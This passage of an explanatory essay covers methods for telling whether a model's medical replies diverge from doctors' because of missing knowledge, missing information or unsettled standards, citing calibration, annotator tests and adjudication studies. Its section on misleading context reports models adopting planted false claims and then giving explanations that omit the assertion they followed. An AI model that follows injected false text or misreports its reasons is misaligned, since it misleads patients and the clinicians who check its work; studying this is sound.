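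Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between its probability for an answer and the true share of experts who would give it. They also prove that the gap exceeds √(V/β) in at most a fraction β of cases, but this guarantee is loose. With β set to 0.05, a V of 0.0005 means that at least 95% of the model's probabilities are within 10 percentage points of the true share. If V is 0.06, as in the urinary example, the limit is more than 100 points, which is useless to the clinic because the gap can never be that large.

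The model's confidence in y is p(y) divided by the probability it gives y after peeking. This ratio is 1 in the first world and 0.5 in the second. Another guarantee is that the share of answers no expert would give is at most the average amount by which the ratio falls below 1. In the second world this limit is 50%, which is exactly how often no doctor would write the culture reply.

### How well pair prediction works

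Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. More than 50 people had labelled each photograph, so the researchers could check the estimates against how the labels were actually split. They compared pair prediction with several other methods, including an ensemble of eight networks whose disagreement served as the uncertainty estimate. They then made the task harder by scrambling the centre of each picture and adding extra classes.

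| | Estimated squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, original task | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Ensemble, harder task | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best pair-trained model, original task | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Best pair-trained model, harder task | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled while its estimate stayed the same. Its networks made the same mistakes, so their agreement was misleading. The pair-trained model's estimate rose with its error.

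The language test was more artificial. A small model learned from varied but true statements how to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". For digit 2,506, which it had not learned, its confidence was 0.53 for saying the digit was even and 0.09 for spelling out "seven". Filtering by this confidence produced a rate of false statements similar to or lower than that of the alternatives, including one that grouped repeated answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does.

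However, the confidence sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it reached about 10,000 on rare, mostly garbled answers. Predicting pairs of whole sentences is hard even in this toy setting, and doctors' replies are longer and more varied. Johnson and colleagues were optimistic that the method would scale to large language models, but the model in this test had only 19 million parameters.

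In another experiment, a model imitated experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew where the ice was unsafe, but the model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected routes across the lake and kept those around it. A model that drafts replies without the patient's chart is in a similar position. Doctors who have read the chart will agree on how to answer each message, even when the model can't tell the messages apart. Pair prediction should therefore detect missing information as well as missing knowledge, but the clinic can't use it to determine which one is the problem.

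### From pairs to panels

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of answers per case. The model predicts a mixture of possible splits in the expert answers. In the second world, it would predict that doctors are unanimous for a culture on half the messages and unanimous against it on the other half. The model is *higher-order calibrated* if this mixture matches the real one among the cases it treats alike. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average spread of expert answers over those cases, and the rest of its uncertainty is epistemic. The proof makes no assumptions about how the answers are distributed.

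A clinic could use this method without retraining its model. It would group messages to which the model gives similar probabilities, collect several doctors' replies to a sample from each group, and use the pattern of votes as the prediction for that group. Ahdritz and colleagues did this with an ordinary image classifier on CIFAR-10H, using 100 groups. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved with more labels per photograph, with a clear gain beyond two.

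The photographs with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops. People recognised these objects easily, so a better model could probably learn to recognise them too. The photographs with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor or ambiguous, and people disagreed about what they showed.

The guarantee applies to the average of a group, so if the model groups a message that has a settled answer with one that divides doctors, both receive the same estimate. The method also requires the clinic to collect more than one answer to the same case. A patient's recovery happens only once, so outcomes can't replace the panel. The mathematics applies equally to doctors, but labelling photographs of trucks and deer takes no special expertise, and the size of the improvement there may not carry over to medicine.

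### Does the model differ from experts more than they differ from one another?

A clinic may also want to know whether replacing one doctor's answer with the model's would make a noticeable difference. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tests this by leaving out each expert in turn. It recommends at least three experts and 50 to 100 cases.

Suppose three doctors answer 100 messages, and we leave out the first doctor. On each message, we check whether her answer or the model's agrees better with the other two doctors' answers. Say she does better on 15 messages, the model does better on 10, and they tie on 75. Counting ties for both, she is at least as good as the model on 90% of messages, and the model is at least as good as her on 85%. We subtract an allowance, ε, from her figure because using a model costs less, then test whether the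 model's figure is significantly higher than the result. We repeat this for the other two doctors, correcting for multiple tests. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the doctors.

The result can depend on the allowance. Here the model is 5 percentage points behind, with a standard error of about 5 points, so it passes against this doctor with an allowance of 20 points but not with 10. Calderon and colleagues used 20 points for experts and only 10 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. That makes sense for labelling research data, but a bad reply harms a patient just as much however expensive a doctor's time is. For high-stakes work, they suggest requiring the model to win against more than half of the experts. A smaller allowance would also make sense.

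At least one of the six models tested passed the test on nine of ten datasets, though sometimes only with example answers in the prompt. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, the models that could read images passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Newer models have since replaced all six.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that a model that always gives the majority answer gets the highest possible score on questions with fixed options. A model that passes the test therefore gives answers about as acceptable to an expert's colleagues as the expert's own, but it may misrepresent how opinion is divided.

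The test requires the same experts to answer all the cases, or at least a large share of them, which is hard to arrange in a clinic where experts work on a duty roster. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human answers for each case, replaces one with the model's, and measures how far Krippendorff's alpha falls over the whole set. The model passes if we can be confident that disagreement has risen by less than 10%.

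With step-by-step prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. About 100 cases were often enough. On CIFAR-10H, where the right labels are known, nine set-ups were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate set-ups did.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha among the humans is below 0.2, because even random answers can begin to pass once alpha falls below 0.1. That rules out questions like the psychiatrists' boundaries scale, where alpha was negative. Their simulations also show that a model can pass by following the larger of two groups with different standards. They suggest testing the model against each group separately if both matter.

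### A model among the clinicians

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) evaluated VERA-MH, an automated test of how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Agreement among the clinicians (alpha) was 0.77, and it fell to 0.76 when GPT-4o was added as a fourth rater.

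Adding the model to a panel of three clinicians dilutes any difference between the model and the clinicians, because half of the pairs in the new panel are still pairs of clinicians. The raw counts avoid this problem by separating the two kinds of pair. On average, the model disagreed with a clinician (232 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17.2%) about as often as two clinicians disagreed with each other (229 of 1,350, or 17.0%).

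This average hides a difference between the clinicians. Each trio had one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists. The psychologist was the dissenter in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one votes, though we would expect about 38 if all three were equally likely to dissent. These counts imply that the psychologist disagreed with each colleague on about 14% of ratings, while the two colleagues disagreed with each other on 24%. The model's 17% lies between the two, so the model might pass a leave-one-out comparison with a counsellor but fail one with a psychologist.

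Similar rates of disagreement can also hide different kinds of error. Bentley and colleagues tested four models as raters, which missed 15% to 23% of the cases in which most of the clinicians saw a high potential for harm. To know whether the models were worse than individual clinicians, we would need the same figure for each clinician, measured against the majority of the others.

The clinicians' agreement was partly due to their preparation. All six worked for the same company, trained on a detailed 30-item form and received feedback between rounds. The psychiatrists who scored chatbots' replies after 90 minutes of training agreed far less. The 0.77 is therefore a benchmark for clinicians who have learned to apply this form, and clinicians elsewhere might disagree more about what a safe reply is.

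### Scoring against a split panel

Most tests reduce a panel's answers to one reference answer and count how often the model matches it. Elangovan and colleagues cite Stutz and others as evidence that uncertain reference answers cause problems for such scores. They add that when uncertainty is high enough, an expert may score no better than someone guessing at random.

One alternative is to give each answer credit equal to the share of the panel that chose it. Suppose doctors are unanimous on 50 messages and split 70 to 30 on another 50. The best possible total is 50 + 35 = 85 points out of 100, so a model with 81 is close to the limit. It could have lost those four points by giving a reply that no doctor chose on four of the unanimous messages, or by giving the minority's reply on ten of the divided ones (losing 0.4 points each). In the first case the model has probably missed something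 that every doctor knows, while in the second it may have made no mistakes.

Reporting scores separately by level of agreement shows the difference. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) does this for an image classifier and for dermatologists, counting an answer as correct if the right condition is among the top three suggestions.

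| Panel of three dermatologists | Classifier | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Two agreed | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None agreed | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The classifier fell short only where the panel was unanimous, which suggests missing knowledge. An average over all the cases would have made this weakness look smaller and more general than it was. In a second dataset the classifier trailed at every level of agreement, but the gap was again largest on the unanimous cases (0.72 against 0.95).

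*STABLEVAL* (2026) uses the whole set of answers to estimate how strict and reliable each annotator is and how ambiguous each case is. This can reduce the influence of a careless annotator. But an annotator who consistently follows a minority standard might also look unreliable, so someone should check the reasons behind those answers before giving them less weight.

All of these methods need a record of each expert's answer. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 public cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three had judged the images good enough to grade in 318 of them, but the researchers could reconstruct three separate sets of diagnoses for only 78. Those 78 were less clear-cut than the 240 excluded cases, so the results may not apply to more typical cases.

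### Two, five or ten experts

A small panel reveals little about a single case. Suppose 70% of the profession would respond to a message by asking for a culture and 30% would prescribe. The middle column below shows how often a randomly chosen panel would still be unanimous. The last column shows the largest share of the profession that could disagree with a unanimous panel, at 95% confidence.

| Doctors asked | Unanimous despite a 70/30 split | Possible dissent if all agree |
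|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | up to 78% |
| 5 | 17% | up to 45% |
| 10 | 3% | up to 26% |

Agreement between two doctors is almost no evidence that the question is settled. Even when ten agree, a quarter of the profession could still think otherwise. A single disagreement proves that the profession is not unanimous, but it doesn't show whether the dissenter had a good reason or misread the message.

Two answers per case are much more informative when pooled across a whole set. In the first world, two replies to each of 100 messages would give an estimate of the unresolved variance within about 0.05 of its true value of zero, far from the second world's 0.25. But pairs can be used to estimate only the average and variance of the splits, and both can be the same in very different sets.

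In one hypothetical set of messages, doctors split 75 to 25 on every message, and the majority favours a culture on half of them and opposes it on the other half. In a second set, doctors are unanimous on a quarter of the messages, half of those for a culture and half against, and evenly split on the rest. Two doctors would agree on 62.5% of messages in either set, and three would all agree on 44%, so two or three answers per message can't distinguish the sets. Five doctors would be unanimous on 24% of the first set and 30% of the second, and ten doctors on 6% and 25%. The difference matters to a clinic because a quarter of the messages in the second set have a settled answer, while none in the first do.

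Larger panels need more cases as well as more doctors. For a question with two possible answers, the guarantee from Ahdritz and colleagues requires about 1,000 messages with two doctors each, or 2,100 with ten, in every group of messages that the model treats alike. That is enough to estimate the pattern of votes to within an average of 5 percentage points. With ten possible answers and five doctors, the requirement rises to about 280,000 messages per group. These are worst-case figures, and a clinic could often manage with fewer, but it should still sort free-text replies into a few types before counting votes, because the requirement grows so quickly with the number of possible answers.

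Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how best to divide a fixed budget between more cases and more answers per case. A sensible plan would be to collect two independent answers to each case in a broad sample, which shows where the model is missing something. Ten doctors could then answer each message in a smaller sample, chosen from those where the model's drafts and the doctors' replies differ most often.

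## How can changing one thing at a time find the cause?

Two doctors' answers to each message can show that a model is missing something, but not whether it lacks a rule or a fact about the patient. A clinic can find out by supplying the rule and the fact separately and seeing which changes the model's answer. The clinic can test for any other cause of divergence by making a change that should change the answer only if that cause is present.

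### Five changes

The clinic can give the model and the doctor every known fact about the patient. It can give the model the text of the relevant guideline, or tell both which standard applies. It can ask the same doctor again a few weeks later, without showing her her first answer. It can also ask other doctors who have seen neither answer. The table shows who should change their answer under each cause, and whom the other doctors should agree with.

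| Change | Missing knowledge | Missing information | Unsettled standard | Expert variation | Expert error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give both sides all the facts | Nobody | Whoever lacked a fact | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, unless the doctor notices her slip |
| Give the model the guideline's text | Model | Nobody | Model, if it had followed a rival guideline | Nobody | Nobody |
| Tell both which standard applies | Nobody | Nobody | Whoever had followed the other standard | Nobody | Nobody |
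| Ask the same doctor later | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Doctor, some of the time | Doctor, if it was a slip |
| Ask further doctors, with all the facts | They support the doctor | They support whoever had the facts | They split by guideline | They split with no clear pattern | They support the model |

The model's drafts vary even when nothing changes, so the clinic needs a batch of drafts before and after each change. With ten drafts in each batch, the clinic can detect only large shifts. If the model prescribes an antibiotic in nine drafts before a change and six after it, chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten. A doctor who has read the chart can't forget it, so the clinic has to ask her about the message alone first, or show different versions to different doctors.

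### The urinary message, step by step

Suppose the doctor read the chart and asked for a culture, while the model saw only the patient's message and usually prescribed an antibiotic. The clinic gives the model the chart and leaves it in place for all the later changes. (The results are inventions.)

| What the clinic does | Model's drafts asking for a culture | Doctors' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the message alone | 1 of 10 | |
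| Adds the chart | 2 of 10 | Culture |
| Adds the text of the test-first guideline | 10 of 10 | |
| Gives only the title of the test-first guideline | 9 of 10 | Culture |
| Gives only the title of the treat-at-once guideline | 0 of 10 | Antibiotic |
| Asks the same doctor two months later | | Culture |
| Asks ten further doctors | | 7 culture, 3 antibiotic |

The chart hardly changes the drafts, so nothing recorded in it explains the difference. A fact that neither the model nor the experts have, such as whether the patient has a fever, could still matter.

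Adding the guideline's text to the prompt makes every draft request a culture. The cause of the original answers could still be missing knowledge, if the model had never learned the test-first rule, or an unsettled standard, if it knew both guidelines and had been following the other one.

Naming a guideline by its title helps tell these two causes apart, because a title is useful only if the model has already learned what the guideline recommends. This model's answer is to order a culture under one title and to prescribe under the other, so it has learned both guidelines. If the titles had made no difference, missing knowledge would have been the better explanation. The doctor also switches to an antibiotic when she learns that the clinic follows the treat-at-once guideline, so her first reply probably came from her choice of guideline and not from a slip.

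The doctor's identical answer two months later is weak evidence that her judgment is consistent, because a doctor who chose between the two replies at random would repeat her first choice half the time. The clinic would learn more by asking her again about a dozen similar messages.

The split among the ten further doctors could come from rival guidelines or from ordinary variation. To find out, the clinic could tell ten other doctors that the test-first guideline applies and another ten that the treat-at-once guideline does. If nine in the first group ask for a culture and only one in the second does, the guideline explains most of the split. The one doctor who still prescribes under the test-first guideline may have overlooked the earlier infection.

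This diagnosis needs 50 drafts from the model, which are easy to generate. It also needs more than 30 replies from doctors, so a clinic could justify the work only for a type of message that comes up often.

### Automatic clarification

Researchers have automated the step of adding facts. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have one model write several clarifications of a question, each filling in an unclear detail differently. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might specify the United States. A model then answers each clarified version several times, and its uncertainty splits into two parts:

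H(q(Y|X)) = I(Y; C|X) + average over C of H(q(Y|X ⊕ C))

X is the question, C is a clarification added to it, Y is the answer and q is the model's probabilities. The left side is the entropy of the pooled answers. I(Y; C|X) measures how much the answer depends on the clarification, and estimates the uncertainty due to ambiguous input. The remaining term is the average entropy of the answers once the question is clarified. This is the formula for mutual information among several models, with clarifications in place of models.

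Suppose the last infection was resistant to the usual drug in one clarification of the urinary message, but not in another. If the model always asks for a culture under one and always prescribes under the other, its total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it due to ambiguity. If its drafts split evenly between asking and prescribing under each clarification, the total is still 0.69 nats, but none of it is due to ambiguity.

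Hou and colleagues treat the remaining spread as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty because they assume that ambiguous input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. This assumption fails when the standard itself is unsettled. If a model has learned both guidelines and divides its drafts between them, its estimated epistemic uncertainty would be high, no matter how many facts about the patient it had.

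The method was tested with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 questions from AmbigQA. The ambiguity term distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with a ranking score of 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and 0.90 when they came from the dataset. Semantic entropy scored 0.55. The main difficulty is therefore identifying the missing detail, which may be easier in a clinic, where staff can use a chart or checklist to decide what to ask about.

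Stronger models have not removed this difficulty. Nahum and colleagues ran the same method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AmbigQA and again got 0.72. They also kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. Smaller models lowered the ranking score by as much as 0.042, although the questions were equally ambiguous. Their own method, which uses interpretations instead of answers, averaged 0.63 over three datasets and three models, against 0.61 for the best method that uses answers. The gain is small, but the method generates 4 to 26 times less text.

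### Can software name the source?

Taparia and colleagues vary one part of the process at a time and measure semantic entropy each time. To test for ambiguous input, they ask the model five paraphrases of the question. To test for knowledge gaps, they ask the question to five copies of the model, each with slightly different extra training. To test for sampling randomness, they ask the same model the same question five times.

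On trivia questions, the paraphrases predicted wrong answers with a ranking score of 0.71 for Llama 3 8B and 0.76 for Gemma 3 27B. Repeated sampling scored 0.73 and 0.64. The knowledge-gap score did no better than chance, perhaps because the five copies came from one model and had only brief extra training, so they shared its gaps. On school mathematics problems, no score exceeded 0.60, and two of Gemma's were well below 0.5, which means Gemma tended to vary more when it was right.

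These scores measure how well each kind of variation predicts errors, not whether it identifies the cause. The label for the paraphrases is especially doubtful, because a paraphrase keeps the question's meaning and so can't reveal that a fact is missing. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, also measure variation across paraphrases, but they count it as epistemic uncertainty because the model is responding to wording rather than meaning. Given the same number, one team would ask the user a question and the other would blame the model. Cox and colleagues have the better argument, because a clear question does not become unclear when a model reacts to its wording.

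Paraphrases are still a useful control. Before concluding that the chart changed the drafts, the clinic should reword the message without adding information. If the drafts change just as much, the facts in the chart may not have caused the earlier change.

Another approach is to look for the cause in the answers. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) collect ten answers to a question and have a second model, o1-mini, explain why they differ. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who took over. The second model can infer from these answers that the question is ambiguous and that the facts are not in doubt.

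Nan and colleagues tested the labels by clarifying each question and measuring how far the entropy of the answers fell, because they had no known causes to check the labels against. For Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, entropy fell by 37% where the label was ambiguity and by 24% where it was a knowledge gap. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 42% and 30%. The drop was larger for ambiguity, as expected, but the labels separate the two cases only weakly. Some of each drop would probably have occurred without clarification, because the test used only questions with unusually scattered answers, and such answers tend to be less scattered on a second try. Asking the same questions again without clarifying them would show how much of the drop occurs anyway.

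They also had o1-mini name the missing knowledge, searched the web for it and added a short passage to the question. With these passages, GPT-4o's accuracy on the physics questions where it was uncertain rose from 30% to 72%. However, a passage found this way may contain more than the one missing fact.

A stricter test needs questions for which the cause of a model's failure is already known. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, built 650 such questions by making controlled changes. They recorded the cause as limited ability if a model failed even with all the right documents. They recorded it as missing documents if the model succeeded with the full set but failed when some were missing, and as ambiguity if it failed on a vague question but succeeded after a clarification.

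They then asked six models to choose the right remedy for each case. The best, Qwen2.5-72B, was right 55% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 49% of the time. Treating every case as ambiguous would have scored 38%. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of the cases with missing documents and 20% of those beyond the model's ability. For example, a model given a clear request for yoga classes in New York and a stray document about London might ask whether the user meant London. Newer models have since replaced all six, but these results are a good reason to test for the cause instead of asking the model to identify it.

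The highest scores come from a probe for missing details in medical questions. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite clear exam questions as vague ones. They then trained a probe on the activations of four small open models to tell the two versions apart. Its ranking scores ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy. Restoring the original wording of the questions it flagged raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points.

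The accuracy gain is good evidence that the missing details mattered. The near-perfect detection is less convincing, because the same procedure produced the vague questions for both training and testing, and the probe may have learned to recognise that procedure's style. The probe also measures only how clearly the question is worded. The urinary message is clearly written, so the probe might not flag it even though the decisive fact is only in the chart.

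### When a model follows whatever it reads

The test with the guideline's text is valid only if the model changed its answer because the text supplied something it lacked. But models also change their answers after reading false text. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) presented 8,627 exam questions in five versions. One version was unchanged, and the other four each added one sentence, true or false, that either made a clinical claim supporting one option or simply asserted that the option was correct. The table shows how often each model chose the false option.

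| Model | After an invented clinical claim | After a bare false assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The true sentences led every model to the right option more than 88% of the time. The smallest model also follows false claims most of the time, so a switch after reading a correct source is weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge. The same switch is stronger evidence in GPT-5.4, which follows fewer than half of the false claims.

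A clinic can measure this for its own model by supplying an incorrect source. The source should recommend a third reply, such as an ultrasound scan before any treatment, because the model already tends to recommend antibiotics and a false passage in favour of them would not change its reply. If nine of ten drafts then recommend a scan, the ten requests for a culture after the real guideline show little more than that the model follows whatever source it is given. If only one does, the real guideline's content probably mattered. Supplying an irrelevant passage of the same length, perhaps about ear infections, shows how extra text alone affects the drafts.

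The false passage must also appear to come from an equally authoritative source. GPT-5.4 moved toward a false assertion by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority, but by only 4 when it came from the patient. Attributing the false passage to the patient would therefore make the model look far more independent than it is.

Asking the model why it changed its answer is not a good substitute for these controls. In the part of the experiment on explanations, 73% to 93% of final responses did not mention the bare assertion the model had just read. The models mentioned it much more often in their written reasoning, but providers of closed models usually withhold that reasoning.

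### When a correct source changes too little

A model can also keep its old answer after reading a correct source. In *HealthContradict* (2025), a test of how models handle conflicting health documents, Llama 3.1 8B kept its wrong answer in 66.5% of the cases where a correct document should have changed it. It also changed 58.7% of its right answers after reading an incorrect document. So if an answer stays the same after the model reads a correct source, missing knowledge may still be the cause.

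Models also often apply a correct source only in part, although the strongest ones do so less. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical guidelines, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the revision in 98% of its replies but applied it fully in only 78%. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 91% and 59%. The replies often left out a condition, such as which patients the new rule covers, or misstated how strong the recommendation was. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence made its replies slightly more accurate but did not significantly increase the share that applied the revision fully.

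Counting only how many drafts switch to a culture would miss such errors, so the clinic should also check whether each draft applies the rule's conditions. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes failing to rely on a source from failing to understand it. The clinic can tell these apart by first asking the model what the guideline recommends for such a patient. If the model answers correctly but still prescribes, it has understood the guideline but not used it.

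Sometimes the model lacks a skill that added text can't supply. Nan and colleagues examined 40 of the science questions and found that the model still got 23 wrong after reading the passage, usually because of faulty logic or arithmetic. If a dose depends on a calculation that the model can't do, giving it the formula won't correct its answer, and the clinic may wrongly conclude that the model knew enough.

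### A guideline that settles the wrong question

Giving the model a guideline can make two answers agree without showing why they differed. Suppose the test-first guideline covers only women who are not pregnant, and this patient is pregnant. The model may still follow it, and the clinic would then record missing knowledge as the cause of the disagreement, even though the guideline does not apply. A doctor who has seen neither answer should therefore decide whether the guideline covers the case before anyone gives it to the model.

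The clinic can also change the case and keep the guideline. If the rule requires a culture only when symptoms return soon after treatment, the model should stop recommending one when the message describes a first infection. A model that recommends a culture in both cases is copying the recommendation without applying the rule. This control detects superficial agreement better than an irrelevant passage does, because it tests the rule's condition.

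### Causes that act together

Changing one thing at a time can fail when two causes are present. Suppose the patient had not mentioned her earlier infection, so that only the chart records it, and the model has also never learned the rule about returning symptoms. The number of drafts asking for a culture might then be:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Message alone | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
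| Message and chart | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Neither the chart nor the rule has any effect alone, so a clinic that tried them separately would wrongly rule out both missing information and missing knowledge. Testing every combination avoids this mistake. With three additions (the chart, the guideline's text and a statement of which standard applies), there are eight combinations, or 80 drafts. A model can easily write that many, but asking doctors to answer several versions of the same message is impractical.

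Two causes can also hide each other when correcting either one is enough to change the answer. If the chart shows a resistant infection, a model given the chart may recommend a culture even without the rule about returning symptoms. A clinic that stopped testing at that point would give the model access to charts and discover the missing rule only when a patient with no earlier culture on file wrote in.

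## When they differ, how often is the expert right?

Even when a clinic knows why a model and a doctor differ, it may not know whose reply was better. The doctor's reply is evidence of the right answer, but how strong that evidence is also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose each message has two possible replies, the doctor chooses the right one 90% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

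| Model is right | They differ | Doctor is right when they differ | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 69% | 2% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% | 1% |
| 95% | 14% | 32% | 0.5% |

The doctor is equally accurate in every row, but as the model improves, her own mistakes cause a larger share of the disagreements, so she is right in a smaller share of them. A clinic that treated her replies as the truth would conclude that the last model was wrong 14% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. The figures in the last column would probably be larger in practice, since doctors and models learn from many of the same texts.

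### What sound adjudication requires

To find out how often each side is right, the clinic needs adjudicators who don't know which reply came from the model. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, online participants gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a physician had written, regardless of who wrote them. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found the opposite bias among physicians at two Nigerian clinics, who tended to prefer care plans they believed a language model had helped to write.

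Removing the names may not hide which reply came from the model. Indian advocates who marked exam scripts for *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) were not told which ones came from models, but the style often made them suspect AI. The clinic should therefore put both replies into the same format first. It should also randomise their order, because physicians in the Nigerian study judged the first plan they read more harshly. Abaluck and colleagues found this effect in the later ratings. They left the early ones out of their analysis because a software fault had always shown physicians the unassisted plan first.

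At least two adjudicators should score each case before they discuss it, because only these first scores show how much they disagreed. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let the more confident person prevail.

The clinic also needs to decide in advance what to do when adjudicators give the same reply different scores. Suppose two adjudicators give the doctor's reply a 3 and a 4, and both give the model's reply a 4. Averaging puts the model half a point ahead, while keeping the lower score puts the model a full point ahead.

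Finally, adjudicators should review a random sample of cases where the model and the doctor agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. The sample has to be fairly large. If adjudicators find no errors in 85 such cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

### Disagreements in 461 urgent care visits

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied disagreements between AI and physicians at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic in California. The AI system was an ensemble of predictive models trained on health records, with added rules based on guidelines, rather than a language model. Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat, and the system used their answers and health records to recommend a diagnosis, drugs, tests and referrals. A physician then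 saw each patient by video and could scroll down to read the recommendations, but nobody knows how often physicians did so.

The study covered 461 visits in June and July 2024. The two sides counted as agreeing only if they matched on the type of diagnosis, the drug and dose, the tests, and urgent and non-urgent referrals. They agreed in 262 visits (56.8%) and differed in 199. Two of four experienced physician adjudicators reviewed each case. The adjudicators scored both sides in all 199 visits with a disagreement and in a random sample of 85 visits with agreement, which the analysis weighted to represent all 262.

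| Share of all visits | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Rated optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Rated potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Rated better than the other side | 20.8% | 11.3% |

The adjudicators scored the AI and the physician equally in the remaining 67.9% of visits. These figures include the visits where the two agreed. If all the unequal scores came from the 199 visits where they disagreed, the AI was better in about 48% of those visits, the physician was better in 26%, and they tied in the rest. On that assumption, the physician's decision was at least as good as the AI's in about half of the disagreements. In about 5% of all visits, the adjudicators rated both as inadequate or potentially harmful.

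The adjudicators' most common reasons for preferring the AI were that the physician had omitted a test, treated without enough evidence, departed from a guideline or failed to refer a patient for in-person care. Physicians were better at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department and at adapting when patients changed their story between the chat and the video call. They could also see signs that had not come up in the chat, such as bleeding on the surface of the eye.

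The AI was better in 40.8% of visits for urinary symptoms and the physician in 9.2%. In Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), co-author Joshua Pevnick says the system was especially good at spotting possible antibiotic-resistant infections and suggesting a culture before treatment. In the constructed urinary case, the doctor asks for the culture instead. Urinary visits made up a fifth of the total but account for about two thirds of the AI's net lead. In the other visits, the AI was better in about 16% and the physician in 12%.

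### How far to trust the Cedars-Sinai result

The adjudicators knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health, which developed the system, paid for the study, and its employees helped analyse the data and conduct the adjudication. Cedars-Sinai runs the clinic as a joint venture with K Health. The scores could therefore be biased, even though researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation.

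The scoring may also have favoured the AI. An "optimal" decision had to follow guidelines, and the system had guideline-based rules built in. The adjudicators read transcripts and did not watch the videos, so they couldn't consider anything a physician saw but didn't mention.

A third adjudicator joined whenever the first two differed by more than one level on the four-level scale. This happened in 114 of the 199 discordant visits but two of the 85 concordant ones. Zeltzer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.756 between adjudicators, but they calculated it from the final scores, after the adjudicators had discussed the disputed cases. Agreement between the adjudicators' first, independent scores was probably much lower.

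The study also leaves out the visits where the AI's assessment was least certain. When the estimated chance that a patient needed emergency care fell in an intermediate range, the system's only recommendation was that the physician consider an emergency referral. These were 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, or 21%. Withholding other advice in such cases may be sensible, but the comparison then omits many cases of uncertain urgency, which the physicians still had to handle.

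### Seventeen alarms from a language model

*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model agent that reviews blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients at home. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, and chose which medical records to look up. It graded 500 readings on four levels, from "not an issue" to "emergency". Three clinicians from a group of six also graded each reading.

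The clinicians were not very consistent. Two of them gave the same reading the same grade 59.7% of the time, and one clinician grading a reading again repeated her grade 75.8% of the time. The agent's grade matched an individual clinician's 62.1% of the time. Of the 467 readings on which at least two clinicians agreed, the agent graded 105 more severely than they did and 38 less severely.

Two physicians then re-graded the 17 readings that the agent had placed at least two levels above the majority.

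| New grade | First physician | Second physician | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as severe as the agent's | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Between the majority's and the agent's | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Same as the majority's | 2 | 1 | 0 |

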